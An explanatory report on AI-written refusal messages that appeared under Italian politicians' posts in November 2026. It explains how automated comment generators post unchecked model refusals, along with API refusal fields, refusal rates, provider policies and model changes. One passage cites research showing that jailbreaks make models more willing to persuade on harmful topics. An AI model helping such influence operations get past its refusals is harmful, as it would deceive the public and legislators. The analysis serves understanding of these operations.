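# AI refusal messages posted under Italian politicians' posts in November 2026

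## What appeared under the politicians' posts

In mid-November 2026, comments that read like an AI system declining a request appeared under the social media posts of Italian politicians from both the governing coalition and the opposition. In some, the system declines to insult a political party. In others, it declines to persuade members of the European Parliament (MEPs) to support a proposal. A claim spread quickly that a network of fake accounts meant for political attacks had malfunctioned and published the refusals instead of the attacks. Teraz.sk's *Pod príspevkami talianskych politikov sa objavili podozrivé komentáre* (2026), a story from the Slovak news agency TASR, repeated this claim on 15 November and attributed it to the Italian media. Conflicting reporting appeared within a couple of hours. Many of the accounts belong to real users, according to Zazoom's *Il problema dei bot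 sotto il profilo di Matteo Salvini* (2026), an aggregator's summary of an article that the Italian news site Fanpage ran the same day.

### Some basic terms

A *language model*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is an AI system that writes text in answer to an instruction. The *prompt* is the instruction and any background given with it. Someone who wants a comment for a politician's page might paste the politician's latest post into the prompt and add a line requesting a short, critical reply. A *refusal* is a reply in which the model declines to follow the instruction. It is ordinary text and appears where the comment would have been.

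Most people type their prompts into a chat window. Software can also send prompts through an *API*, an interface that takes a prompt from a program and returns the model's reply.

A *bot account* is a social media account that software operates. A *fake account* pretends to belong to a person who does not exist or does not control it. Many accounts are both, but a person can run a fake account by hand, and a real person can let a program post from their own profile. The Italian coverage often treated the two as the same. Il Giornale's *“Si devono vergognare”. La verità di Carlo Fidanza sulla “rivolta” dei bot* (2026), for instance, describes "bots" as the false profiles that populate the web. Fanpage's objection is about who owns the accounts, so it doesn't settle whether software was posting from them.

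Several headlines also used the word "revolt". Zazoom's *Non posso insultare un partito La rivolta dei bot* (2026), which summarises a story by the news site Open, describes an uprising of AI agents in command of armies of bots. If the comments are what they look like, a language model simply returned a refusal and a person or a program posted it.

### From the first comments to the last reports

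The date of the first comment is uncertain. Zazoom's *Non posso scrivere un messaggio per insultare uno specifico partito politico* (2026) reports that on the afternoon of 14 November the newspaper Il Fatto Quotidiano said the comments had appeared in the previous two days, which would mean they began around 12 November. On 15 November, Domenico Giordano wrote in il Giornale's *La guerra dei bot ai politici* (2026) that they had been arriving "for some days". Postilla's *Bot sotto i post di Salvini* (2026), which compares coverage in sixteen Italian outlets, dates them from 14 November.

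That last date is also when the press noticed the comments, and a start date taken from the first news stories will tend to be too late. Giordano was also looking at different pages, those of MEPs on the European Parliament's agriculture committee. Comments may well have begun there before anyone saw them under the posts of Matteo Salvini, whose name led most of the headlines. The reports do not give the time of any single comment, so 12 November is only a reasonable guess.

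Early in the afternoon of Saturday 14 November, la Repubblica reported that suspicious accounts had been telling members of the national parliament, MEPs and ministers that they could not carry out a request. Zazoom's *Rivolta dei bot contro i politici italiani* (2026), which carried the story at 14:08, suggested in its title that recent outages at Microsoft and in AI services were to blame. At 17:06, Sky TG24's *Bot contro politici italiani sui social* (2026) named three recipients (Salvini, Carlo Fidanza and Dario Nardella) and printed an example of each type of refusal. It said the probable cause was a malfunctioning network of automated accounts.

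The reports covered more politicians as the evening went on. Zazoom's *Commenti tutti uguali sotto il post di Salvini* (2026), at 17:43 and apparently from Corriere della Sera, describes many identical comments in English under one politician's post. Zazoom's *Messaggi bot sotto il post di Salvini* (2026) relays a report from the news agency LaPresse that Salvini's party, the League, called the comments "worrying". At 20:28 il Giornale published the text of a video in which Fidanza described the comments on his own pages. An hour later there was a new version of the Corriere story, and Zazoom's *Commenti identici sotto i post di Salvini Fidanza e Nardella* (2026) places the identical comments under three politicians' posts. The broadcaster TGcom24 also reported both types of refusal that night, according to Zazoom's *Non posso insultare uno specifico partito* (2026).

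The story reached Slovak and Swiss media on the morning of Sunday 15 November. The Swiss report, *Technische Störung deckt Kommentare von KI-Bots in Italien auf* (Fehlmann, 2026), described comments, presumably written by AI, under the Instagram posts of several Italian politicians. Around noon, Giordano's article extended the list of recipients to six MEPs, all on the agriculture committee, and quoted a new and more detailed wording. Giordano thought the comments probably came from a mixture of fake accounts, bot accounts and authentic profiles. Fanpage's article on real users appeared within minutes of Giordano's.

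According to Postilla's comparison of the coverage, also dated 15 November, the outlets agreed that the comments were identical, in English, and contained a phrase typical of a chatbot declining to insult a party. They disagreed about who had written them, and Postilla concluded that no explanation had yet been confirmed. By the early hours of 16 November, la Repubblica was writing about political bots in general. Zazoom's *La battaglia dei bot* (2026) summarises that article, whose examples include attacks on the Russian dissident Alexei Navalny and activity linked to China and Iran, which OpenAI reported.

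### The two types of refusal

Corriere and Postilla both describe the comments as English, but the Italian press printed them in Italian. Any English version made from the newspapers is therefore a translation of a translation, and its exact wording should not be relied on.

The insult refusal is the shorter of the two. Sky TG24 renders it as "I cannot write a message aimed at insulting a specific political party." LaPresse's Italian version uses a different word for "aimed at" and puts the adjective in a different place. Both could be translations of the same English original, so the difference is not evidence that the comments themselves varied.

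The sentence leaves out which party was to be insulted. The League is the obvious guess, since the comment appeared under a post by its leader, but an account supporting the League could equally have asked for an insult to one of its rivals and posted the same comment. People could therefore blame either side, and Fidanza complained in the video that left-wing politicians and newspapers were insinuating that the right had given the orders.

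Sky TG24 and il Giornale both print a refusal to write a message intended to convince "specific MEPs to support a legislative proposal". The Italian sentence is identical in both outlets, which suggests a shared source, perhaps the League, since Sky TG24 gives its examples directly after the party's description of the comments. It would be a mistake to count them as two independent sightings.

Giordano's article in il Giornale opens with a longer version of the persuasion refusal. The system offers to help with "a neutral and factual comment on the CMO proposal", a planned change to the EU's rules for farm markets, but declines to write one "aimed at convincing specific MEPs to sign a pledge or support amendments". Giordano does not mention the language of the original. The abbreviation is a small clue that it may have been translated from English, because CMO is the English form and Giordano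 has to explain the Italian one, OCM, later in the article.

The longer version reveals much more about the request behind it. Someone seems to have asked for a comment pressing particular MEPs to sign a pledge and back amendments to a particular law. A network built for insults would have little apparent reason to post such a comment. The early account of "planned political attacks" explains the insult refusal well enough, but it is a poor fit for the persuasion refusal. One operation may have made both kinds of request, or news reports may have mixed up two unrelated sets of comments.

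All of this assumes that the comments are genuine output from a language model. The published case for that rests on their phrasing, from which Giordano infers that a system such as ChatGPT or Claude produced them. This is a fair inference, since such systems often offer a neutral alternative. A person could also copy or imitate a refusal and post it on purpose, and Il Giornale raised that possibility in both of its articles.

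### Who received which refusal

The reports name seven recipients. Four appear only in Giordano's article, which does not give their parties, so the table lists the parties they won their seats with in 2024.

| Recipient | Party and office | Refusal | Platform | According to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matteo Salvini | League; party leader, deputy prime minister | Insult | Not stated | Zazoom (from LaPresse), Postilla |
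| Carlo Fidanza | Brothers of Italy; MEP, leads the party's delegation | Insult | Not stated | Zazoom (from Corriere), Postilla |
| | | Persuasion, both versions | Facebook and Instagram for the longer one | il Giornale (14 November), il Giornale (15 November) |
| Dario Nardella | Democratic Party; MEP | Insult | Not stated | Zazoom (from Corriere), Postilla |
| | | Persuasion, longer version | Facebook and Instagram | il Giornale |
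| Stefano Bonaccini | Democratic Party; MEP | Persuasion, longer version | Facebook and Instagram | il Giornale |
| Camilla Laureti | Democratic Party; MEP | Persuasion, longer version | Facebook and Instagram | il Giornale |
| Salvatore De Meo | Forza Italia; MEP | Persuasion, longer version | Facebook and Instagram | il Giornale |
| Raffaele Stancanelli | League; MEP | Persuasion, longer version | Facebook and Instagram | il Giornale |

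Salvini is the only one of the seven who is not an MEP. He is a minister in the national government, so he cannot vote in the European Parliament or table or support amendments there. A comment urging MEPs to sign a pledge would be pointless on his page, and the reports that match a wording to his posts mention only the insult refusal. The other six all sit on the agriculture committee, which has to work on the CMO proposal. They come from three parties that govern together (Brothers of Italy, the League and Forza Italia) and from the opposition Democratic Party, so committee membership explains the list of six much better than party does.

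The evidence for insult refusals under Fidanza's and Nardella's posts is weaker than the evidence for the rest of the table. It comes largely from the late version of the Corriere story, which took a sentence about one politician's post and applied it to three. Postilla says the same, but it was summarising other outlets. Sky TG24 names the three men and prints both refusals without saying who received which. In the video, Fidanza himself describes an attempt at persuasion. He says bots had orders to make him vote a certain way in the European Parliament, and that the same thing happened to Democratic Party colleagues on the committee. Only Salvini may have received the insult refusal, and the news stories may have merged the two as they grew, though nothing in the reports rules out that Fidanza and Nardella received both.

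It is also only partly clear which platforms the messages appeared on. Giordano mentions both Facebook and Instagram but does not say which MEP received what on each. Fehlmann mentions only Instagram and refers to "several" politicians. According to Giordano, the same message, with slight variations, began to appear automatically each time one of the six MEPs posted. Giordano does not say how soon after a post the comments appeared or how many accounts posted them.

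None of the other coverage gives a count of comments or accounts either. The reports describe "several" or "numerous" comments, and Zazoom's summary of the LaPresse story notes that the story gives no number. Sky TG24 mentions hundreds of fake accounts, but as part of a general description of how such automated systems work, not as an estimate for this case.

The case against the first explanation is vague in the same way. Zazoom's page on the Fanpage article states that many of the accounts are real users, but elsewhere it states that the bots are linked to real users' profiles "in some cases". The second statement is much weaker, and it is compatible with software posting through accounts that real people own.

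## How software can publish a refusal by mistake

A language model only returns text, so a program or a person has to post that text on a politician's page. A *comment generator* is software that requests a comment from a language model and passes the reply on for posting. Sky TG24 suspected that an automated chain of this sort was behind the Italian comments. Posting a refusal by accident is quite an ordinary mistake, and it can happen without any fake or automated accounts.

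### The path of one comment

Suppose someone has set up a comment generator to leave comments about the CMO proposal under MEPs' posts, and an Italian MEP posts a photo from a visit to a dairy farm.

The generator first picks a post by a politician on its list and retrieves the text and the author's name. If the list is out of date or too broad, the comment will go to someone who can't carry out the request.

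Next the generator assembles the prompt by joining a fixed instruction, which the operator wrote once, to details that change each time. The instruction might be to write two friendly sentences asking this MEP to sign a pledge, and the details would be the MEP's name and the text about the dairy farm. If a detail is missing, the comment may thank the wrong person or leave a gap where the name should be. The prompt also largely determines whether the model will refuse, because the model has little else to go on. A request to explain the CMO proposal and a request to put pressure on a named MEP can get very different replies.

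The software then sends the prompt to the model, which usually returns a usable comment. It may instead return a comment cut off by a length limit, a refusal, or nothing at all. If the fixed instruction was in English, a refusal could well be in English even though the operator wanted an Italian comment. That would explain English refusals under Italian posts, although an operator who wanted English comments would have got the same result.

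The fault occurs in the next step, when the generator passes on the model's reply. In the simplest design, the generator treats any text it receives as the finished comment. This works as long as the model does what the prompt asks, so the operator may have no reason to think about it. The same fault occurs in ordinary commercial software. *Anthropic Stop Reasons in Production*, by the developer Gabriel Anhaia, describes a product whose code logged a polite refusal as a normal answer and displayed it to a customer.

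Finally, an account tries to post the text. This fails if the platform rejects the text or the account has lost access. Otherwise the refusal appears under the photo of the dairy farm, because it is a well-formed sentence and the software has no check that would stop it.

### Posting by program and posting by hand

The last two steps can work in two ways. In a fully automatic design, a program finds new posts, sends the prompts and publishes the replies, and nobody reads a comment before it appears. The accounts it uses may be fake or belong to real people who have given the program access.

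The alternative is a campaign page, where an organisation invites its supporters to write to MEPs and offers to help with the wording. A supporter chooses an MEP and presses a button. The page sends a model the prompt, which the supporter probably never sees, and displays the reply as a draft for the supporter to copy and paste under the MEP's post. Some pages might post the draft themselves once the supporter approves it. This kind of page is a newer version of the template letter that campaigns have long asked people to send to their representatives.

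Many people who read the draft would notice a refusal and not post it. Others would copy and paste it without reading, or would not know enough English to see what was wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the page drafts 300 refusals and nine in ten supporters notice and give up. The other 30 refusals would still be posted. A program with no check would post all 300, but 30 near-identical comments are enough to make politicians and journalists suspect a bot network.

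In both cases, someone looking at the politician's page sees an account name, a time and a sentence in which an AI system declines a request. According to Zazoom's summary, Fanpage reported that many of the accounts belong to real users. That fits a campaign page better than a network of invented people, but it does not rule out the automatic design.

Timing would help distinguish a program from people posting by hand. A program can post within seconds, at any hour, from many accounts at once. People are slower and less regular, and some would add their own words. Il Giornale reported that the comments appear automatically after each new post, which sounds like the work of a program. But a campaign that alerts its supporters to each new post would produce a similar pattern at a slower pace. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, should have the posting times that would settle the question.

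### How a refusal comes back from the API

Software can fail to notice that a model has refused, largely because of how providers return refusals. Nobody has established which model wrote the Italian comments, but the press mentioned OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both companies publish instructions for developers who use their APIs.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three ways in which a request can fail to get the answer it asked for:

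- A classifier, meaning a separate system that screens for breaches of Anthropic's policies, can halt the reply. The API then attaches a marker, the value "refusal" in a field called stop_reason.
- The request can fail a validation check, in which case the API returns an error code.
- The model can decline in its own words. This refusal arrives as a standard text response.

Every successful reply includes a stop_reason field, which gives the reason the model stopped writing. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists "end_turn" as the most common value. It means the model finished normally, and Anthropic advises developers to use the response in that case. A refusal in the model's own words is a finished piece of text, so it would presumably carry this value too. Anthropic tells developers to always check the field, and its sample code uses it to sort replies, returning the text whenever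 a reply ended normally. A developer who copied that code would catch the classifier's refusals but would still pass on refusals the model wrote itself.

The Italian comments look like unmarked refusals. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives an example of a marked refusal in which the reply is empty and a separate field holds a policy category and a one-line explanation that Anthropic's system declined the request because it could enable cyber harm. The named categories cover cyberattacks, biological harm, the development of competing AI models and attempts to extract a model's reasoning, and a general category covers everything else. Software that didn't check for refusals would have no text to post, or only a fragment if the classifier interrupted the reply partway through. The longer refusal under the MEPs' posts, which offers a neutral comment, reads much more like something a model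 wrote in reply to the prompt.

Similarly, OpenAI's *Structured outputs* describes a separate "refusal" field for requests that specify a fixed format, where the reply must fit a set of labelled parts so that another program can read it. A refusal may not fit those parts, so the API reports it separately for the developer's code to handle. A simple generator of social media comments has little need for a fixed format, because each comment is only a sentence or two.

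In August 2024, a developer posted an example on OpenAI's forum in the thread *The refusal in the API is always null*. A plain-text request about bomb-making got the reply "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." The API put this reply in the field for ordinary content, left the refusal field empty, and gave the normal reason for stopping. Other developers replied that the refusal field matters only when the request specifies a format. The example shows that the API can return a refusal as an ordinary answer, but it is weak evidence about how OpenAI's current models behave, because it is more than two years old and involves GPT-4o mini, a small model of that time.

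When a request fails because of a technical error, the API returns an error code and a description of the problem instead of a reply from the model. OpenAI's *Error codes* lists, among others, 401 for an incorrect API key, 403 for a request from a country OpenAI does not serve, 429 for too many requests or an exhausted credit balance, and 500 and 503 for faults and overload on its own servers. Anthropic has a similar list, with 529 for overload. A refusal, even a marked one, comes with the code 200, the standard web signal that a request succeeded, so Anthropic warns developers that monitoring only error rates will miss refusals. Refused requests in a batch are also reported as "succeeded". An operator who watched only for errors would not have noticed that refusals were being posted.

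The table sets out what a generator with no checks would publish in each case, using Anthropic's labels.

| What happens | What the API returns | What a generator with no checks would post |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the comment | Text, with "end_turn" | The comment |
| The model declines in its own words | Text, presumably with "end_turn" | The refusal |
| A classifier blocks the reply | The marker "refusal", with no text or only part of a reply | Nothing, or a fragment |
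| The reply reaches its length limit | Text, with "max_tokens" | A comment that breaks off |
| The request fails | An error code | Normally nothing |

This counts against the early suggestion that outages at Microsoft and in AI services caused the refusal messages. A service that is down returns an error or nothing. If a badly written generator had posted the error, the comment would have contained a code or a technical message about overloaded servers, and the examples in the Italian press contain neither. If the examples are genuine, the model was working well enough to process a prompt and return a refusal.

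The cybersecurity expert Alessandro Orlowski told Sky TG24 that the link with the Microsoft 365 fault was weak, unless the operators used that software to organise their prompts. He suspected a change of model instead. An outage might still have contributed indirectly, for example if a generator switched to a backup model that refused more often.

### Why refusals arrive together

The number of refusals posted depends on how often the model refuses. In a hypothetical example, a program requests 500 comments from a model and posts every response. A 2% refusal rate would produce 10 refusals and 490 ordinary comments, while a 60% rate would produce 300 refusals and 200 ordinary comments.

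The number of visible refusals is therefore a poor guide to the size of an operation. Ten refusals could come from 500 requests with a 2% refusal rate, or from about 17 requests with a 60% rate. In the first case, readers would have taken hundreds of generated comments for ordinary ones. There isn't even a count of the Italian refusals, so any estimate of how many comments the generator produced would be a guess.

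It is also worth asking whether a generator could run for a long time before anyone saw a refusal. Suppose the model refuses 1% of requests, and the requests are independent, which means that the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of any other. Each request has a 0.99 chance of producing a comment. The chance that 300 requests produce no refusal at all is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. An operator who sent 300 requests would have a 95% chance of at least one refusal, and would get three on average. Under these assumptions refusals should turn up now and then from the beginning. A sudden burst would be very unlikely: with 500 independent requests and a refusal rate of 2%, the total would hardly ever exceed 20.

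Requests from one generator are not independent, though, because they share most of their prompt. Whatever leads the model to refuse one is usually present in the others too. In an extreme case, the model always refuses 1% of prompts and never refuses the other 99%. An operator who writes one prompt and sends it 300 times will then get either no refusals (a 99% chance) or 300 (a 1% chance), although the average is still three.

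| 300 requests, 1% refusal rate overall | Average number of refusals | Chance of no refusals | Chance that all 300 are refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent requests | 3 | About 5% | Practically zero |
| One prompt, which the model either always or never refuses | 3 | 99% | 1% |

A real generator would fall somewhere in between. With its fixed instruction, the model might refuse 60% of requests, for example. Whether a particular request succeeded would depend on the politician's post and on chance, since models usually choose their words with some randomness. If the operator changes the instruction or the provider changes the model, the refusal rate can jump for all requests at once, so a generator that had worked for months could fill a politician's page with refusals in an afternoon.

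Anthropic's documentation offers some support for this. Anthropic writes that a refused request will usually be refused again if the developer resends it to the same model, and that continuing a conversation after a refusal will bring more refusals. If a generator kept all its requests in one long conversation, a single refusal could therefore make it refuse everything that followed. Anthropic is describing refusals by the classifier, but those a model writes itself probably cluster too, at least when the prompt stays the same.

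The shared prompt also explains why the refusals read alike. A model that declines a request often restates it, so refusals of the same instruction will tend to mention the same pledge and amendments. Randomness in the choice of words leaves small differences between them, like those Il Giornale found under the MEPs' posts. Other outlets described comments that matched word for word. Those fit better with a generator that ran the model once and gave everyone the same text, or with people copying one another.

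Both patterns can occur even if the accounts belong to different people. If 500 strangers press the same button on a campaign page, the model receives much the same instruction 500 times.

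## Why the model refused, and why the refusals surfaced in mid-November

Nobody has identified the model behind the Italian comments or seen its prompt, so an explanation of the refusals has to start from the wording of the comments and the kinds of requests that the large providers want their models to decline.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. At that stage, it will produce an insult as readily as any other continuation. The company developing it then trains it on examples of good replies and on ratings of its own answers by people or other models. Some of the examples are refusals, so the model becomes more likely to decline requests like those the company wants declined.

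The model has a tendency to refuse certain kinds of requests rather than a list of forbidden ones, so a borderline request can succeed in one wording and fail in another. "Explain why MEPs should support this amendment" and "convince this MEP to support this amendment" ask for almost the same comment, but only the second sounds like pressure on a particular person.

Training also affects what a refusal looks like. In August 2025 OpenAI described safe completion, a training method that rewards a model for giving the most helpful answer the rules allow rather than simply refusing. Such training should produce replies like the longer refusal under the MEPs' posts, which offered a neutral comment. Claude models often offer alternatives too, so the offer doesn't show which company's model wrote the refusal.

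### What the providers' rules say

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers from using its services for political campaigning, lobbying or election interference, with no exception for honest lobbying. They also forbid spam, impersonation and harassment.

A second document, the Model Spec, describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave and sets a different limit on political content. It allows persuasive political writing for a broad audience but rules out content designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or groups by exploiting their particular characteristics.

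Anthropic's usage policy once banned lobbying outright, including attempts to influence legislators' decisions on particular laws. A revision effective September 2025 narrowed the ban to activity that deceives people or disrupts democratic processes, and to the targeting of voters and campaigns. The new wording would probably allow a campaign of real citizens openly writing to their MEPs, but it would not allow a network of invented citizens. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should be balanced on contested political questions but also willing to make the strongest case for a position when a user asks.

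Both companies revise these documents often, so a change later in 2026 could alter the comparison with the Italian comments. In these versions, OpenAI's ban on lobbying is the closest match for the persuasion refusal, since pressing an MEP to sign a pledge or back amendments is lobbying in the ordinary sense. The refusal also resembles the Model Spec's distinction between a broad audience and specific people. But it is stricter than the Model Spec requires, because the model offered only a neutral text, not a persuasive one for the general public.

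The insult refusal is harder to match with a written rule. Neither company's policy specifically mentions insults to a political party, and a rude sentence about the League hardly amounts to harassment. A model could still decline to write one, because training against abusive language tends to make models refuse milder cases too.

The match in wording makes it more plausible that the comments are real refusals, but it is poor evidence of which model wrote them. Domenico Giordano, in il Giornale, named ChatGPT and Claude only as examples, and other companies' models decline political requests in similar terms. Refusals also tend to repeat the request, so "specific MEPs" and "pledge" may have come from the operator's prompt rather than any company's rules. Someone might even have added an instruction to stay neutral to the software as a precaution, and it then clashed with the rest of the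 prompt.

### How often models refuse political requests

Anthropic tested several companies' models in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair asked for the same kind of text from opposite political sides, and a Claude model graded the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about 3% of the requests and Claude Opus 4.1 about 5%. Meta's Llama 4 refused 9%, and xAI's Grok 4 refused almost none.

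These rates come from prompts for ordinary political writing, such as an essay in favour of a policy, not for messages to a named legislator. Most current models would probably have answered the request behind the Italian comments if it had looked like an essay question. The refusals suggest that the prompt looked like more than that, or that the model was unusually strict.

Models often comply with much worse requests. For *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025), Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues sent 13 models 2,200 malicious prompts set in Britain, some asking for invented claims about members of parliament. Most models broadly complied. The few that refused also turned down harmless questions about elections, and refused more often when the prompt asked for a right-wing perspective. Refusals in that study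 therefore depended partly on the subject and the political side, not just on how much harm the text could do.

The wording of a prompt also affects whether a model refuses. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models try to persuade a simulated person, whether or not they succeed. Many models were often willing to try even on harmful topics, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training, made them more willing. An operator can therefore change the refusal rate substantially without changing the model.

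All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for models on sale in November 2026 could be higher or lower. None of them tested the exact request at issue here, a short comment that presses a named MEP to sign a pledge.

### A stricter replacement model

Alessandro Orlowski, the cybersecurity expert Sky TG24 quoted, thought the operators had been relying on an old model. He said Anthropic and OpenAI often replace models with more advanced ones that have stronger safety limits. Requests that the old model granted would then start to fail.

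If this is right, the model should have changed shortly before the first refusals appeared, around 12 November. The same accounts should have posted ordinary comments before the change, and the refusals should have begun abruptly.

Model retirement alone would not produce a refusal. According to OpenAI, a model no longer accepts requests through the standard API after its shutdown date, and according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to retired models fail. Make, a service for building automations without much programming, warned its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any automation calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. They had to choose a replacement themselves. A comment generator that relied on a retired model would have stopped producing comments until someone picked another model, unless its software was written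 to switch automatically.

So Orlowski's explanation depends on both a withdrawn model and a switch. The withdrawal dates are public. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) covers the last large group of withdrawals before the comments appeared, which included versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*, a Japanese list compiled from the providers' pages, gives the Anthropic and Google dates around the end of November.

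| Date | Models | What happens to requests | According to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 | They fail | Make |
| 23 October 2026 | Seventeen OpenAI model names | They fail | Digital Matters, OpenAI |
| 30 November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | They fail | oaoage, Anthropic |
| 1 December 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google sends them to a newer model | oaoage |
| 11 December 2026 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and others | They fail | OpenAI |
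| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | They fail | OpenAI |

None of these dates falls in the days before 12 November. The table may be missing a smaller retirement that week, because OpenAI's page lists only upcoming shutdowns and the company sometimes withdraws preview models with about two weeks' notice. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models.

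The Google entry is the closest to what Orlowski described. From 1 December, requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash go automatically to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and the customer pays the newer model's price. If an operator did nothing, a different model would answer the same prompt. But this change came more than two weeks after the comments.

The October shutdown could still have been the cause if the generator stopped working on 23 October and the operator took three weeks to fix it by switching to a newer model. The operator is at least as likely to have switched ahead of the December shutdowns, which OpenAI announced on 11 June. Someone who put the job off until the final month would have done it in mid-November. Small, cheap models such as GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano are a natural choice for writing comments in bulk, and both were on the December list. On 14 October OpenAI also announced that it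 would withdraw GPT-4o mini, another cheap model.

A model can also change while the operator's settings stay the same. Some OpenAI model names end in "latest" and refer to whichever version is current, so a new release just before the comments would have pointed to this explanation. However, endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* lists no general-purpose text model from OpenAI between 26 October and 17 November. The company released two image models and a cybersecurity model in that period. It could still have adjusted an existing model or its filters without a release. A thread titled "Model automatic change with no conf change" was active on OpenAI's developer forum on 14 November, but the title doesn't identify the model or what changed, so it is only a lead.

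Orlowski's other premise, that newer models are stricter, is also questionable. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused slightly less often than the older Claude Opus 4.1, and Anthropic loosened its written rule on lobbying in 2025. A newer model may well refuse a prompt that its predecessor accepted, but that depends on the prompt and the models.

The best evidence on whether the model changed would be the model named in the generator's settings before and after the refusals surfaced. Without access to those settings, a researcher could look for earlier comments by the same accounts. If the accounts had been posting fluent comments about the same pledge in October, a change of model would be much more likely.

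### The outages

La Repubblica and Open linked the comments to faults at Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Postilla. Il Giornale wrote that the bots had apparently begun to reject their orders when systems went down. Carlo Fidanza, one of the MEPs who received the comments, blamed recent faults in well-known "operating systems".

The timing does look striking, because the comments seem to have begun on 12 November, the day of the first reports of the Microsoft outage. *Microsoft outage nears 12-hour mark, with no clear timeline for full recovery* (Pala, 2026) dates those reports to 16:17 GMT (17:17 in Italy). Microsoft declared the incident over at 17:10 Italian time the next day, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

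The outage mainly affected email, though, and nothing in the reported sequence of failures would make a language model more reluctant to write about MEPs. Office Watch, summarising Microsoft's preliminary report, traces the outage to a fault in the servers through which users connect to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. A Windows fix that Microsoft had installed in July made those servers freeze under heavy load. Their traffic moved to healthy servers, which then froze too, and in under two hours more than 80% had stopped responding.

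The disruption did affect AI services, which may be how the two stories became linked. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours*, reported that ChatGPT and Claude had trouble with their Microsoft 365 connectors, which let a chatbot look things up in a user's Microsoft account. Anthropic warned in *Elevated errors affecting the Microsoft 365 connector* (2026) that requests for mail, calendars, Teams chats and SharePoint files might fail. OpenAI, in *Elevated errors affecting the Microsoft 365 connector* (2026), listed connectors and apps as the only affected part of ChatGPT. A generator that sends its prompts straight to the API doesn't use these connectors or apps.

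If the operators kept their prompts in Microsoft 365, the one exception Orlowski allowed for, the model might have received an empty or incomplete prompt. But the longer refusal is so specific that the model must have received the important instructions.

OpenAI and Anthropic also had service problems. OpenAI's *Elevated errors affecting logins, sign-ups, and ChatGPT features* (2026) records a login outage on 11 November and raised error rates for some API requests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Claude Login and Service Problems on Nov. 13* (2026) describes the login and API problems at Anthropic that day as separate from the Microsoft fault. API problems matter more here than a broken mail connector because they could have caused the comment generator to switch to a stricter backup model.

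In that case the refusals should have come in short bursts while the main model was unavailable and stopped when it returned. On 15 November, Giordano still wrote that the comments appeared whenever one of the six MEPs posted. That fits badly with a fault that had ended by Friday evening, although a generator might have stayed on its backup model after the main one recovered. The comments' posting times would largely settle this.

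AI services also have faults so often that one shortly before the refusals surfaced could easily be a coincidence. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Issues* (2026) covers an incident on 5 November, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT is experiencing elevated conversation errors* (2026) covers another on 25 November. Most days between 5 and 30 November came within a week after an incident at OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft.

### A changed prompt or a new campaign

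The operator could have caused the refusals by changing the prompt, even if the provider changed nothing. Suppose the original prompt was for a friendly comment about animal welfare and farm policy, and someone then added the MEP's name and an instruction to convince the MEP to sign. That edit would turn a request for a general opinion into plain lobbying. The model might accept nearly all requests of the first kind and refuse most of the second.

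Some developers had a practical reason to edit their prompts that month. OpenAI was due to shut down its reusable prompts, which developers store with the company and call up by reference, on 30 November, and it told customers to move the text into their own software. Someone copying an old prompt across might also have rewritten it. However, nothing links this operator to that feature, and people often rewrite prompts for reasons an outsider could not discover.

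A change to the prompt should be visible in the comments. Earlier comments from the same accounts would be about the same subject but make a vaguer request, and the refusals would echo the new instruction. The two versions of the prompt would prove the change, but only the operator, or possibly the provider, has them.

A new campaign would explain the timing even more simply. On this account, the model would have refused the request in September too, but nobody had made it yet. When the operator launched the campaign, many of the first requests failed, and the refusals appeared under the MEPs' posts at once. If so, the accounts should have posted nothing about the pledge before about 12 November, and the comments should have begun when the campaign did. The launch date of the animal-welfare petition to which a later analysis tied many of the comments is therefore better evidence about the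 timing than any provider's status page.

A new campaign seems the most likely of these explanations for the persuasion refusals. It accounts for their subject and recipients as well as the timing, and it doesn't require an unrecorded change of model. Orlowski's explanation remains possible, particularly if the operator switched models shortly before or after the launch.

The insult refusal under Matteo Salvini's post is the main difficulty, since it doesn't fit a campaign about farm rules. If an unrelated operator started posting refusals in the same few days, a shared cause such as a model update would explain the timing better than two separate mistakes. But the insult comments may have been jokes or imitations by people who had seen the first refusals. Imitation would be unlikely if the earliest insult refusal came before the persuasion refusals attracted any attention.

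The refusals may also have started earlier, and less suddenly, than the press reports suggest. None of the published reports describes a search of comments from September and October, which would show whether anything changed in mid-November.

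## Who was behind the comments

By midday on 15 November, politicians and newspapers had suggested five possible sources for the comments: a network hostile to the League, accounts working for the politicians themselves, lobbyists, people protesting against AI filters, and someone staging a malfunction on purpose. Many of those suggesting them had a stake in the answer. Postilla, which sorts outlets by political leaning, found the League's accusation mostly in the headlines of right-leaning outlets, while the left-leaning Il Fatto Quotidiano pointed out that politicians from both sides had received the comments. Carlo Fidanza, whose party, Brothers of Italy, governs with the League, gave a quite different account of the comments from the League's, so the disagreement was not only between left and right.

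### A network hostile to the League

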